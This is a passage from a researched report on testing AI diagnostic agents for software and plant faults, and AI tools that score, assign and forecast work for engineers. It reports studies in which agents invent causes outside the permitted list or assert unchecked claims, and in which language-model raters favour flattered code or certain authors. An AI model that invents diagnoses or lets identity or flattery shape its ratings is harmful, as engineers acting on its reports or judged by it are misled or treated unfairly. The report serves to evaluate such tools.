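A tool can also collect all the evidence it needs and still give the wrong diagnosis. Qwen3-14B, a small model, did this in 21.7% of the online-shop cases. Testers therefore have to score the answer and the evidence separately.

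### How investigations go wrong

*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) analyzes the investigations themselves, using 5,000 runs in which ten combinations of agent and model each tried to diagnose 500 injected faults. Nine combinations used Qwen3.5-Plus and one used Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the same agent, Sonnet found the faulty service in 90.0% of cases and Qwen in 79.2%.

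Even when the agents named the right service, they were poor at tracing how the fault spread through the system. No combination averaged above 0.67 on its correct cases, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and invented links between services. Failed runs also tended to be longer than successful ones, so length is not evidence that an investigation was careful.

Two of the authors then coded all 154 failed runs of that agent by hand and sorted the errors into three families. The table gives two common errors from each family and the share of each model's failed runs that contained each one. A run could contain several errors.

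| Family | Error | Sonnet 4.6 (50 runs) | Qwen3.5-Plus (104 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence never gathered | Claiming that a fault spread between two services without checking the calls between them | 54% | 68% |
| Evidence never gathered | Making no comparison with a healthy period | 26% | 52% |
| Evidence misread | Misreading which side of a call the data described | 86% | 62% |
| Evidence misread | Taking silence or missing data as a sign of health | 30% | 44% |
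| Unsupported reasoning | Inventing a cause outside the permitted list | 82% | 20% |
| Unsupported reasoning | Keeping an early hypothesis despite contrary evidence | 28% | 35% |

Sonnet, the stronger model, failed less often than Qwen and in a different way. Qwen mostly overlooked evidence, while Sonnet more often found it but misread it. A company that upgrades its model should therefore expect fewer errors but also new kinds, and a reviewer used to looking for missing checks may not notice misread evidence.

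Researchers disagree about whether better instructions can correct these errors. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports that, across five models, the main failures persisted in the more capable ones and rewriting the prompts did not resolve them. Lu and colleagues had more success with a package of prompts and tools that profiles the available data before the first query and makes the agent audit its own conclusion. It raised accuracy in all 14 combinations tested, by between 3.5 and 35.1 points. However, agents did not misread the direction of calls significantly less often, so the package seems to help them more with finding evidence than with interpreting it.

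Results also depend on the harness, the program that feeds the model data and carries out its actions. Wang and colleagues ran one model, GLM-5.1, in several harnesses. It collected complete evidence in 38% of the train-ticket cases in a basic loop and 81% in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Accuracy rose much less, from 55% to 67%, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would miss most of the improvement.

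### Results from newer models

Newer models score considerably higher on the final answer. In October 2026 Bi and colleagues tested six models on 90 of the public cases that passed their screening. GPT-6.1 Sol, run in Codex at a high reasoning setting, did best, with a correct first answer in 88.9% of cases. With only 90 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 81% to 94%. Bi and colleagues did not score the evidence, so it is unclear whether the gap that Wang and colleagues found has closed.

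The study also changes what a buyer should look for. Many specialised products follow a procedure that experts wrote in advance. Five published agents of this kind averaged 16% to 53% on three mid-priced models, while three simple harnesses that left the reasoning to the model averaged 65% to 77%. Statistical and causal methods scored 6% to 39%.

One case suggests why. A shop's inventory service had lost its connection to the programs behind it, so the shopping-cart service got refusals whenever it called inventory. Inventory produced no errors because it was no longer receiving requests. The cart's log held 43 refusal lines before the fault and 609 during it. An agent that followed fixed procedures chose one that never read logs, and it identified the cart as the cause. A statistical method that looked for rising numbers ranked inventory's collapsing request count second to last among 373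 metrics. The simple harnesses found the refusals and identified inventory as the cause.

A single run can be misleading, especially with a weaker model. GPT-6 Luna in Codex scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three runs over the same 90 cases. It got about a third of the cases right in some runs and wrong in others, compared with 7% to 8% for the stronger Sol. The payment company should run every test case at least three times and report how often the answer changes, but count the three runs as one incident.

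### What three deployments have reported

Meta's Diviner has the most detailed published evaluation of the three. It named the exact cause in 45% of all scored investigations and narrowed the search to the right subsystem or mechanism in 60%. Its mean groundedness, a score for how well claims follow from cited evidence, was 80%. Because this is an average, it does not mean that 80% of reports were free of unsupported statements.

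| Class of fault at Meta | Exact cause | Useful direction | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, hardware and network | 55% | 65% | 80% |
| Traffic and scaling | 42% | 65% | 74% |
| Slow performance | 41% | 55% | 61% |
| Capacity and quotas | 40% | 55% | 69% |
| Code releases and defects | 40% | 54% | 67% |
| Publishing of AI models | 38% | 46% | 72% |
| Memory leaks and exhausted resources | 30% | 45% | 66% |
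| Experiments and their rollout | 25% | 36% | 62% |

These groundedness scores could average 80% only if nearly every case was an infrastructure fault, so the overall figure must cover a different set of investigations or categories. Code releases, the class closest to the payment tool's job, scored 40%, barely above the 36% at which the payment tool breaks even with a five-minute check. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to missing data. To diagnose a faulty experiment, for example, the agent needs a history of which users were in it and when.

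In a controlled comparison, Diviner and a plain Claude agent running on the same Claude model investigated the same past incidents from the same alert data. Diviner's average score for the exact cause was 30%, 11 points higher than the plain agent's (95% interval: 3 to 20), and it finished in about half the time. Their scores for direction and groundedness did not differ clearly. The experiment supports the claim that Diviner's procedures, tools and controls together find more causes, but it does not show which of them produce the improvement.

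The best-known result is weaker evidence because nobody assigned the incidents at random. In teams that had written their own procedures for Diviner, the time between detection and mitigation was about 52% shorter (95% interval: 45.7% to 57.9%) for incidents in which engineers used it. In teams without such procedures, it was between zero and 10% shorter. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that differences in adoption, staffing or the mix of incidents could explain some of the gap.

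That effect can be large. Suppose familiar incidents take 20 minutes to fix and unfamiliar ones take 100, with or without the tool. If 85% of the assisted incidents are familiar but only 40% of the unassisted ones are, the assisted incidents average 32 minutes and the unassisted ones 68. A tool that does nothing would appear to cut repair time by 53%. The narrow interval around Meta's figure does not rule this out, because it reflects only chance variation.

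Kuaishou, a Chinese video company with more than 200,000 services, has used a diagnostic system since October 2025. *KRCA* (Jiang, Feng et al., 2026) reports that the system identified both the faulty service and the type of failure in 82% of 483 emergencies. The engineers responsible for the affected services established the true cause in later reviews. If they had read the system's report during the emergency, their reviews were not fully independent of it.

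Most of the misses occurred either because services lacked the metrics the system needed to keep tracing the fault or because several services failed at once. Average time to find the cause fell from about 52 minutes before deployment to 11.8 minutes after it, but this comparison can't separate the system's effect from that of any other improvements Kuaishou made between the two periods.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the system on 300 sampled failures that a separate team of five engineers had labelled. The system named the right service first in 88% of them and the right type of failure in 79%, so it got both right in at most 79%, below the 82% from daily use. The emergencies in daily use included problems that staff had contained before they became full failures, some of which may have been easier to diagnose.

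Lenovo's OpsAgent, which Luo and colleagues described in 2025, was right in 84% of incidents overall. It scored 97% on an easier group of incidents and 54% on the rest. These figures imply that about 70% of the incidents belonged to the easier group. With an even split, the tool would have scored about 76%.

### Why these percentages cannot be ranked

The scores of 84% for OpsAgent, 82% for Kuaishou's system and 45% for Diviner don't show which performs best, because each team counted different incidents and accepted different answers.

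| Result | Incidents | What a correct answer names | Source of the accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diviner, 45% | Meta incidents with a reliable reviewed outcome | The specific mechanism that caused the failure | Responders' reviews, with an AI judge doing the marking |
| KRCA, 82% | 483 emergencies from system faults | The service and the type of failure | Reviews by the engineers responsible |
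| KRCA, 88% | 300 sampled failures | The service | A team of five engineers |
| Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol, 88.9% | 90 screened public cases | A service, program instance or server from a list | Labels in the original datasets |

An answer counts towards KRCA's 88% if it names the affected component, but Diviner's exact-cause score requires the cause itself. If the payment tool reported "authorisation service" when the real cause was that service's 13:55 configuration, its answer would be correct under KRCA's rule but not under Diviner's.

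Results for a single tool vary just as widely. OpsAgent, which scored 84% at Lenovo, found the right service in 45.8% of the cases that Lu and colleagues used. They could not run the stage in which it learns from past cases, and they warn that this may understate its ability. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* points out that OpsAgent trains on 60% of the cases in the original OpenRCA benchmark while some rivals train on none, so its results there could overstate its ability relative to theirs.

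A fair ranking requires the same incidents, data and scoring for every tool. Bi and colleagues' test and Meta's comparison with the plain Claude agent both meet that standard. A company choosing between two vendors can also meet it by running both tools on faults it injects itself.

### Marking written diagnoses

A diagnosis is easy to mark when the tool picks a service from a list. A written explanation is harder, and many studies have marked it by how closely the text resembles the engineers' own account. Suppose the engineers wrote, "A configuration change in the authorisation service caused payment timeouts." If the tool writes the same sentence with "notification" in place of "authorisation", nine of its ten words match, but the engineer on call undoes the wrong change. If it writes "Card approvals stalled after someone edited the approval server's settings", it is right but shares almost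 no words with the engineers' sentence.

More sophisticated measures compare meaning as well as words, but they don't test whether the cause is right either. Tran and colleagues used one of them, BERTScore, to score eight models. On incidents at Microsoft Azure, the models' average scores for their first answers ranged only from 77.5 to 81.7 out of 100, which gives a buyer little basis for choosing between them. The team warns that a prediction can score highly while naming the wrong cause. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) makes the same criticism and adds that such scores are least adequate when a fault has passed through several services.

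The usual alternative is an AI judge, a language model that compares each diagnosis with the accepted cause. Tran and colleagues decided against one because, they argue, models tend to favour their own answers, a general model lacks the specialist knowledge, and its marks change between runs. Ghosh and colleagues use a judge because they have thousands of investigations to mark, but they check its marks against people's.

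To check the judge, two experts independently scored a representative sample of investigations using the same marking guide. They did not see the judge's marks or know which version of the agent had produced the work. After the experts settled their disagreements, the team compared their marks with the judge's and revised the guide where the judge had made systematic errors.

A buyer should ask for the judge's two error rates, because even a fairly good judge can distort the result. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct diagnoses and 20% of incorrect ones. A tool that is correct 45% of the time would then appear correct 51.5% of the time (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.2). If the company knows both rates from the experts' sample, it can calculate the true rate: (51.5 − 20) / (90 − 20) = 45%. The error rates may differ between classes of fault, so the sample has to cover each class.

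A judge's rate of agreement with experts doesn't show whether it can detect errors. If a tool is right 82% of the time, a judge that accepts every diagnosis will agree with the experts 82% of the time and detect no errors. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, and gives this judge a score of zero. It is (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *a* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance.

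Agreement between human reviewers also needs to be corrected for chance. Lu and colleagues had two people check the answer keys for 500 faults, and the two agreed on 97.4% of their decisions. But each approved almost 97% of the keys, so they would have agreed about 93.6% of the time by chance, and kappa was only 0.59.

### Gas compressors and other physical plant

The compressor station has so few labelled faults that engineers have to supplement them with simulation and harmless interventions. A technician can test the gas-alarm function by holding calibration gas to a detector, which produces a real high reading without a leak. An engineer can imitate drift by slowly shifting a detector's signal.

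Calibration gas reaches one detector, whereas gas from a leaking seal spreads and may set off several in an order that depends on the ventilation. A tool tuned on calibration tests could end up treating an alarm from a single detector as harmless. The test set therefore needs simulated leaks that start small, close to one detector and far from the others.

Scarce data can also make a test look larger than it is. One bearing failure may yield thousands of short vibration recordings. If engineers split them at random between tuning and testing, the tool can score well by recognising the machine rather than the fault. Engineers should keep all recordings from one failure in either the tuning set or the test set, and count them as one case.

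Control systems make it easy to mistake a symptom for a cause. Suppose dirt builds up in a gas cooler. The gas gets warmer, the controller opens the cooling-water valve further, and the temperature returns to normal. Only the valve's position still looks wrong, so the tool diagnoses a faulty valve. A useful test includes several faults that the controls hide this way and gives no credit for naming the part that compensated. It should also use data sampled quickly enough to show which reading changed first.

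A diagnosis must also be physically possible. The tool might report that a gas alarm is false because the flow into the station matches the flow out. If 100 kg of gas pass through each second and each meter is accurate to 1%, the two readings can differ by up to 2 kg per second with no leak. That comparison can't detect a leak of 0.1 kg per second, which could bring the air in a sealed room of 1,000 cubic metres to natural gas's lower explosive limit of about 5% in roughly six minutes. Testers should fail any report that relies on matching flows to rule out such a leak.

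For this reason, the station should grade the tool's physical argument separately from its conclusion, much as Misra and colleagues separate the diagnosis from the recommended action. A control-room engineer can check whether the claimed cause could produce the size, direction and timing of the readings. If the tool's diagnosis is a drifting detector but the reading jumped within two seconds, the explanation fails, even if the detector is later found to be drifting.

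### A test plan for Example B

The plan below tests the payment tool against the criterion already set for it. Under that criterion, the engineer may undo a release that the tool identifies as the cause of an incident, after comparing servers with and without that release. The suggested numbers of cases are for a company with 30 services and a few incidents a month.

| Stage | Cases | Condition for moving on |
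|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | 120 faulty releases, four per service; 60 other faults that begin soon after a harmless release; 20 failures with logs or metrics missing | For reports that blame a release, the lower end of the accuracy interval is above 36%; the server comparison exposes at least 80% of the wrong ones; the tool abstains in all 20 cases with missing data |
| Replay | The 40 most recent incidents with an established cause | The tool clearly beats the rule "blame the latest release", and fails the control run without monitoring data |
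| Shadow mode | Three months, and at least 20 incidents | Half of the correct reports arrive before the engineer's own diagnosis, and monitoring systems do not slow down |
| Supervised use | Six months of incidents | Repair is no slower with the report than without it |

The 60 faults that follow a harmless release matter most, because they show whether the tool investigates or just attributes the fault to the latest change. Some of them should make a service go quiet, as the inventory service did. The company chose the mix of faults, so it should reweight the results to match last year's faults before comparing the tool's accuracy with 36%.

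Two engineers establish the cause of each replayed or live incident before seeing the tool's report. They then mark the report separately on whether it identifies the exact cause, points in a useful direction and gives evidence for each step. A report that identifies the right cause but leaves out a step passes on cause and fails on evidence. The team can hand the marking to an AI judge after comparing its marks with the engineers' on about 100 reports, including many wrong ones.

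During supervised use, the company randomly chooses, for each incident, whether the on-call engineer sees the report immediately or after 15 minutes. This provides the comparison missing from Meta's 52% figure. With 20 incidents in each group, the trial can detect only a large difference, so it may have to run longer than six months to measure time saved.

The team locks the versions of the model, instructions and data connections before injecting the first fault. If the supplier replaces the model during shadow mode, the team repeats the injected faults and the replays before counting another live incident.

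## Testing a tool that assesses engineers, assigns work or forecasts delivery

Testers can break a payment service on purpose and see whether the tool in Example B finds the fault. They can't do this with an engineer's performance, so much of the evidence for Example A has to be indirect. The company should test and approve each of Example A's three functions separately because they need different evidence. For example, accurate forecasts don't show that the scores are fair.

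| Function | What to compare | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Scores, and independent expert reviews of the same work | Past ratings may contain the bias that the test is looking for |
| Assignment | Who gets career-building work, and how well a randomly chosen engineer does it | The company normally sees only the chosen engineer's results |
| Forecasting | Predicted and actual dates on later projects | Teams can drop features to meet a date |

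### Whether the score measures contribution

A score has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure, which in Example A is an engineer's contribution. The company has to define contribution before it can test whether the score measures it. For a senior engineer on the payment platform, the definition might include reliable software, sound design decisions and help that improved colleagues' work. If the tool reads only tickets and code, it has no record of a design mistake she talked the team out of in a meeting.

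Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines, employers can use three kinds of evidence to show that a selection procedure is valid (EEOC, 2024). Content evidence shows that the procedure covers important parts of the job. Criterion-related evidence shows that its results correlate with job performance. Construct evidence shows that it measures a characteristic important for doing the job well. According to the guidelines, evidence good enough for a pass/fail screen may not justify ranking people. For example, a tool might reliably detect that someone's work has stopped, but not whether the engineer with the 30th-lowest score contributed less than the one with the 31st.

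For Example A, the company could ask several senior engineers from other teams to review a year's work by 30 colleagues, without seeing names, scores or past ratings. It can also edit copies of real records in ways that should have a known effect, which is the nearest equivalent to fault injection.

| Change to a copy of the record | What should happen to the score |
|---|---|
| Split ten tickets into thirty smaller ones | No change |
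| Double the amount of AI use | No change |
| Add comments praising the code | No change |
| Delete five months, as if the engineer had been on leave | No change, or no score |
| Remove the most difficult piece of work | It falls |
| Add evidence of help that improved a colleague's work | It rises |

The test with flattering comments is there because such comments can bias a language model's evaluation of code. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) describes how a comment implying that an expert wrote the code can make the evaluation more favourable, while "I'm new to coding" can make it less so. Needless complexity can also distort the evaluation, even when it doesn't change what the program does.

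Effort is easier to estimate than contribution. In *Predicting Expert Evaluations in Software Code Reviews* (2024), a Stanford team asked ten experienced Java programmers to judge 70 commits (saved sets of code changes), then used a statistical model to predict their judgments from the code.

| Question about each commit | Agreement among the experts | Model's correlation with their average |
|---|---|---|
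| How long would it take to write, debug and test? | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| How difficult was the problem? | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| How experienced is the author? | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| How maintainable is the code? | 0.52 | 0.30 |

The model did best on hours and worst on maintainability, which matters more to people who later have to change the code. Even the result for hours needs caution, because the experts estimated the time and nobody recorded how long the developers had actually taken. The paper also describes training the model on all but one expert's ratings and testing it on the remaining expert's. The model would then have been tested on the same 70 commits it had learned from, so it could do worse on new ones.

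### Activity counts, AI use and gaming

Counts of tickets, commits or hours online measure activity. An engineer who spends two weeks working out how to delete a service may close one ticket, while a colleague who patches that service every day closes ten. An opinion article in Observer says that people who take frequent short breaks to manage anxiety, or who think best offline, may also score poorly on these measures.

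AI use is an even weaker proxy because it measures an input, but employers have adopted it. The work-software company monday.com commissioned Nielsen Media Research to survey 200 directors and senior managers in Singapore, and 87% had changed how they evaluate staff. Of those, 75% now reward how often someone uses AI and 63% give more weight to critical thinking, AsiaOne reports.

People respond to being measured in this way. *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure* (Sugue, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 developers in five countries by the technology company Adaptavist. In it, 52% said they use AI more than they need to in order to meet their employer's expectations, 47% said their employer judges them on how much they use AI rather than on the quality of their work, and 58% said AI use was becoming a formal performance metric. In a survey of 700 practitioners and managers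 commissioned by the software company Harness, 54% of developers feared evaluations linked to their AI use. According to IT Brew, 55% wanted data for improvement kept apart from data for performance reviews, and 49% wanted a say in defining the metrics. The companies behind these surveys sell technology to employers, and the surveys record opinions, not how much people game the metrics.

A measure can pass its validity test and fail six months later because people have learned how to raise their scores. Suppose the number of tickets engineers closed last year correlated well with expert reviews of their work. Once pay depends on that number, engineers split their tickets, and the count rises by 40% while the platform gains no more features than before. The company should repeat the expert review after launch and look for scores that have risen without a similar improvement in the work.

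### Whether the same work gets the same score

Reliability is easier to test than validity. The company runs the tool ten times on one engineer's record, then shuffles the documents and runs it again, to see whether its output changes. This test is necessary for tools that use language models. *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed with human assessors almost as well as the assessors agreed with one another, but that the models' scores for identical messages varied.

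Suppose repeated scores for the same engineer have a standard deviation of 4 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between two engineers' scores then has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points (4 × √2), so a gap of less than about 11 points could come from variation in the tool. If the 30th-lowest score is 58 and the next ten lie between 59 and 63, another run could put different people on the redundancy list. Averaging ten runs would reduce the 11 points to about 3.5, but it would not correct an error the tool makes every time.

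Supervisors also disagree when they rate the same people. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) combined 132 samples and estimated the reliability between supervisors at 0.65, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The figure was 0.68 for non-managerial jobs and 0.57 for managerial jobs. An earlier analysis, *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, estimated the overall figure at 0.52.

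With a reliability of 0.68, one supervisor's ratings would be expected to correlate at only about 0.82 (√0.68) with even a perfect measure of performance. A vendor that reports a correlation of 0.95 has probably built a tool that reproduces that supervisor's rating habits, or has tested the tool on ratings used to train it.

Expert code reviewers may agree even less. The figures in the Stanford study describe the average of all ten experts. The standard conversion formula implies that two individual experts' ratings of maintainability would correlate at only about 0.10, and their estimates of total time at about 0.31. Experts may agree better about an engineer than about one commit, because a year's work contains many commits, but a single reviewer is a poor benchmark for the tool.

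Agreement between several AI models doesn't solve this problem, because models that learned from similar text can share the same mistakes. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), four models that rated themes drawn from survey comments each agreed with the human ratings 76% to 79% of the time. Two of the models tested agreed with each other 87% of the time.

### How well language models rate work

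The most favourable study, *From Text to Insight* (2026), compared ratings by several models and by people on 744 pieces of written knowledge work against the consensus of outside experts. The best models' ratings had a correlation of up to 0.62 with that consensus, compared with 0.50 for the combined human ratings. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, the best model would put two randomly chosen pieces in the same order as the experts about 71% of the time, compared with 67% for the combined human ratings. Newer models were also much less prone than GPT-4 to the halo effect, in which one good or bad impression affects every other judgement.

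Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, show how much the result depends on having an objective standard. They gave GPT-5-mini three tasks. The first, rating the chief executives of S&P 500 companies, has no such standard. They told the model to put the worst 20% in the lowest category, but it put only 0.2% there. When it rated five executives at a time, that rose to 0.8%. Human managers also tend to avoid low ratings.

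For the second task, the model wrote job applications at five set quality levels, and a separate instance rated them. On an ordinary five-point scale, the ratings missed the intended level by an average of about 0.75 points when applications were rated singly and about 0.51 when five were rated together. A company could test its tool in the same way, using engineers' records written to known levels of quality. People should write these records, because a model may rate a similar model's writing accurately only because the two share standards of quality.

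The third task had a clear standard. Online workers had typed text from 100 hard-to-read images. Raters saw each worker's result on only ten of them and knew that the average worker got 42.5% right. Someone who gets three out of ten probably had some bad luck, so the best estimate of their overall result lies between 30% and 42.5%. Rilke and Sliwka's figures imply that the model would estimate about 36% and that human raters would average about the same, though their individual ratings varied widely. When human raters knew that the rating set the worker's bonus, their ratings were nearly 10 points higher, while the model's didn't change. The model's average error was 8.9 points smaller than the human raters' without a bonus and 12.6 points smaller with one.

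A year of engineering work is more like the first task than the third, because it has no count of correct answers and no known distribution to compare with. The first task also covered a full year, but its prompt gave only each executive's name and company, so the task doesn't show how well a model would judge a detailed record of a year's work.

Other research uses models to score comments that managers have already written. *Taking It Easy* (Speer, Perrotta and Kordsmeyer, 2024) used six datasets containing thousands of comments. Models trained for this task scored the comments more reliably than human coders did, and general-purpose ChatGPT models performed similarly to the trained ones. But the scores can be no better than the comments. For example, a model cannot score an engineer's mentoring if the manager never mentions it.

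Drafted appraisals need a separate test, because an appraisal can give a fair overall rating and still contain a false statement. Reviewers can mark each statement in 30 drafts as supported, unsupported or contradicted by the record. If each draft contains 20 statements and 95% of all statements are supported, a draft contains on average one that isn't. With these errors spread at random, about 64% of drafts would contain at least one. Reviewers should also ask the engineers what important work the draft left out, since checking its statements can't reveal omissions.

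### Bias that depends on who did the work

Language models can rate work of the same quality differently depending on who appears to have done it. In *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (2026), AI reviewers approved solutions written by women more often than solutions written by men, although the code was comparably correct. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites an experiment on more than 1,000 economics papers in which models rated papers higher when they were labeled with a top male author or an elite institution than when the same papers were anonymous.

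The direction of the bias is hard to predict. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that nearly all of the 22 models tested across 70 professions favoured women. Other hiring studies found different results, and the paper suggests that the wording of the task and the job description may affect the outcome. A company therefore has to test its own tool with its own instructions.

The most useful test changes only an engineer's identity. Testers copy the engineer's record, replace the name and pronouns, run both versions through the tool several times and compare the average scores. Because each record is compared with its own copy, the test works even when the company employs few people from the group concerned. Testers can use the same method to vary age, nationality or a reference to parental leave.

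Removing names from the records is sensible but may not be enough. *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* found subtle signs of gender in how people wrote their requests for code. Telling the model to be fair is even less reliable, since such instructions often reduce bias only superficially, according to *Prestige over merit*.

### Why most flagged engineers may be doing well

Even a fairly accurate tool can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose six of the 120 engineers in Example A are truly underperforming, and the tool flags 80% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the others.

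| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly underperforming | 4.8 | 1.2 | 6 |
| Performing adequately | 11.4 | 102.6 | 114 |
| Total | 16.2 | 103.8 | 120 |

The tool flags about 16 engineers, but only 30% of them correctly (4.8/16.2). The other 11 or so are doing their jobs adequately. If the head of engineering chose ten of the flagged engineers at random for redundancy, she would on average dismiss seven who are performing adequately.

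The figure is low because the base rate, the share of engineers who are underperforming, is only 5%. Adequate engineers outnumber underperforming ones 19 to 1, so a small error rate among the adequate engineers produces more false flags than a high detection rate among the six underperforming ones produces correct flags. Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. The tool classifies 89.5% of engineers correctly, but a tool that flagged nobody would classify 95% correctly.

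For half of the flags to be right, the tool could wrongly flag no more than about 4% of the adequate engineers. For 90% to be right, the limit would be just under 0.5%, or less than one of the 114. A company this size can't verify such performance. If the tool catches five of six known cases, its true detection rate could still be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

A forced distribution makes the problem worse. If the company sets the tool to put 20% of engineers in the lowest category, it will put 24 people there, and at least 18 of them will be performing adequately.

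A second assessment helps if it is independent. Suppose a team lead with the same error rates reviews the flagged engineers' work without knowing who was flagged. About five engineers would stay on the list, 77% of them correctly. If the team lead knows about the flag and looks for reasons to agree with it, much of that gain disappears.

### A promotion gap that could be chance

Suppose the company promotes 12 of 80 engineers in one group and 3 of 40 in another after managers see the tool's scores. The rates are 15% and 7.5%, so the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.5. US enforcement agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This four-fifths rule comes from the same guidelines on selection procedures, which apply it to race, sex and ethnic groups.

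The ratio of 0.5 clearly fails the rule, but it is based on only 15 promotions. If the company had chosen all 15 people by lottery, the group of 40 would have received three or fewer promotions about 19% of the time. A 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.15 to 1.7, so the data are compatible with anything from a severe disadvantage for the smaller group to an advantage. Moving two promotions from the larger group to the smaller one would have made the promotion rates equal.

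The EEOC accepts that a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant. A company can then look at a longer period or at the same procedure's results elsewhere. Courts also consider sample size. Constangy's *Woefully thin statistics doom adverse impact claim* describes a US judge who found a man's statistics about a promotion process insufficient, partly because the sample was relatively small.

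An employer would be wrong to conclude from this that the process is fair. It should:

- stop using the scores in promotion decisions while it investigates;
- compare the groups at each step, from assignments and scores to managers' recommendations, to find where the gap begins;
- run the identity test on the engineers whom managers considered for promotion;
- ask reviewers who don't know the outcome to compare those promoted with those who narrowly missed;
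- combine several years of results, and look for an equally valid procedure with a smaller gap.

If the same rates continued for four years, the smaller group would receive 12 of 60 promotions. Fewer than 2% of lotteries would produce a result that low. The calculation treats each year as independent, which overstates the evidence because many of the same engineers would appear in all four. Waiting four years to act would also be unfair to the engineers, so the employer should start with the checks that don't need large numbers.

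Federal enforcement in the United States has weakened. In September 2025, the EEOC told staff in an internal memo to close complaints based only on a policy's unequal effects, according to The Independent's *Civil rights agency drops a key tool used to investigate workplace discrimination*. In October 2026, the agency submitted a rule for White House review that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its guidelines. The rule is expected to take effect in January 2027. Withdrawing the guidelines would not by itself remove the risk of claims, because the liability comes from the Civil Rights Act, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The arithmetic is useful to employers whether or not the rule takes effect.

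### Who gets the work that leads to promotion

A promotion gap between two groups of engineers may start with project assignments. Suppose that only engineers who have led a project get promoted, and that half of the project leaders in each group do. In the larger group, 24 of 80 engineers led a project and 12 were promoted, a rate of 15%. In the smaller group, 6 of 40 led a project and 3 were promoted, a rate of 7.5%. The whole gap comes from the decisions about who leads projects, so an audit of the promotion meeting alone would miss it.

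The company should list the kinds of work that usually come before a promotion, such as leading a project or redesigning a major service. It can then compare how often the tool gives that work to different groups, including part-time staff and people back from leave. It should also count the work that rarely helps a career, such as routine maintenance, because groups can get the same number of tickets but a very different mix of work.

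Past assignments can also affect later scores. Suppose two equally able engineers each succeed at 80% of the major tasks they are given. The tool assigns each task to whoever has more past successes, and chooses at random if they are tied. Once one engineer succeeds, that engineer gets every later task. After ten tasks, one has about eight successes and the other has none, so the tool appears to have chosen well. Observer describes a similar risk with the label "low potential", which can become self-fulfilling by reducing someone's access to demanding assignments.

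A company can test for this loop before launch by simulating a year of assignments for a team of identical engineers. If a few end up with most of the major work, the assignment rule is creating differences between them. In live use, the company should check whether engineers' scores rise after they receive better assignments. Under the EEOC's guidelines, agencies expect an employer to examine any individual procedure that plays a significant part in continuing assignment patterns caused by earlier discrimination, even if the overall selection rates look fair.

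Random assignment provides the missing comparison. Excluding urgent or dangerous work, the tool could give one in five suitable tasks to a randomly chosen qualified engineer. After 200 such tasks, the company can compare time taken, defects and reviewers' judgements with those for similar tasks that the tool assigned in the usual way. If the results are much the same, the tool's ranking adds little, and rotating the work would give more people useful experience with little loss of speed or quality.

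### Whether forecasts beat simple baselines

Forecasting is the easiest function to validate. The company builds the tool on projects that finished before a cutoff date and tests it on projects that started later. For each test project, the tool should receive the ticket list as it stood on the forecast date. The final list includes work that the team discovered during the project, which would reveal part of the answer.

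The tool should beat two simple baselines. The first multiplies the team's planned duration by its usual overrun. If past projects took a median of 1.3 times as long as planned, a 20-week plan becomes 26 weeks. The second is the simulation that draws at random from past weekly ticket counts. Both cost almost nothing, so a language-model tool that merely matches them isn't worth its price or the personal data it uses.

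The results that matter for delivery forecasts are the average error in days, whether projects mostly finish later than forecast, and whether the stated probabilities hold. Of projects given a date with 85% confidence, about 85% should finish by that date. If only 14 of 20 do, the dates look too optimistic. But even with sound forecasts, there is about a 7% chance that 14 or fewer would finish on time, so the company needs more projects before it can be sure.

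Some projects will still be running when the test ends. If the company forecasts 20 projects in January and scores only the 12 that have finished by July, it leaves out many of the slow ones. An unfinished project whose forecast date has passed counts as a miss, and the others can't be scored yet. Testers should also record any features the team dropped. During the trial, they should hide the forecasts from the teams, because a team that sees a date may work towards it.

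Recent research on AI estimation does not go as far as this test. In *Agile Story Point Estimation with Large Language Models*, Shetty, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) had four models estimate story points for 16 software projects. Story points are a team's own relative measure of effort, with no fixed conversion into hours. Without any examples, the models' estimates had average correlations of 0.24 to 0.38 with the points teams had assigned. Two of the four beat earlier models trained on 80% of each project's data, which reached 0.32 to 0.33. Five examples spread across a project's range of points raised the best model's average to 0.45.

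That is a real improvement for a team with no history, but 0.45 is still a modest correlation. Results also varied between projects, with the best model's correlation at 0.61 on one and 0.25 on another. More importantly, Shetty and colleagues compared the models with other estimates rather than with the time the work took. If a team habitually underestimates database changes, a model that reproduces that habit will score well and the project will still be late. A correlation also can't reveal a consistent bias, because estimates that are always half the true effort correlate perfectly with it.

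Coding agents create a further problem for any forecast based on history. A team that adopts one may write code twice as fast but then wait for reviewers, so old ticket counts no longer describe its pace. The company should check recent forecasts separately and discard older data if including it makes the errors larger.

### Which uses the evidence supports

The best argument for assessment tools is that human assessment is also poor. Two supervisors often disagree about the same person, and human raters become more generous when money is at stake. A model can apply one marking guide to everyone, so an engineer with an unfair manager might reasonably prefer it. Testers can also rerun it on altered records, and no manager would tolerate being tested that way. On well-defined work, a model can be more accurate than people.

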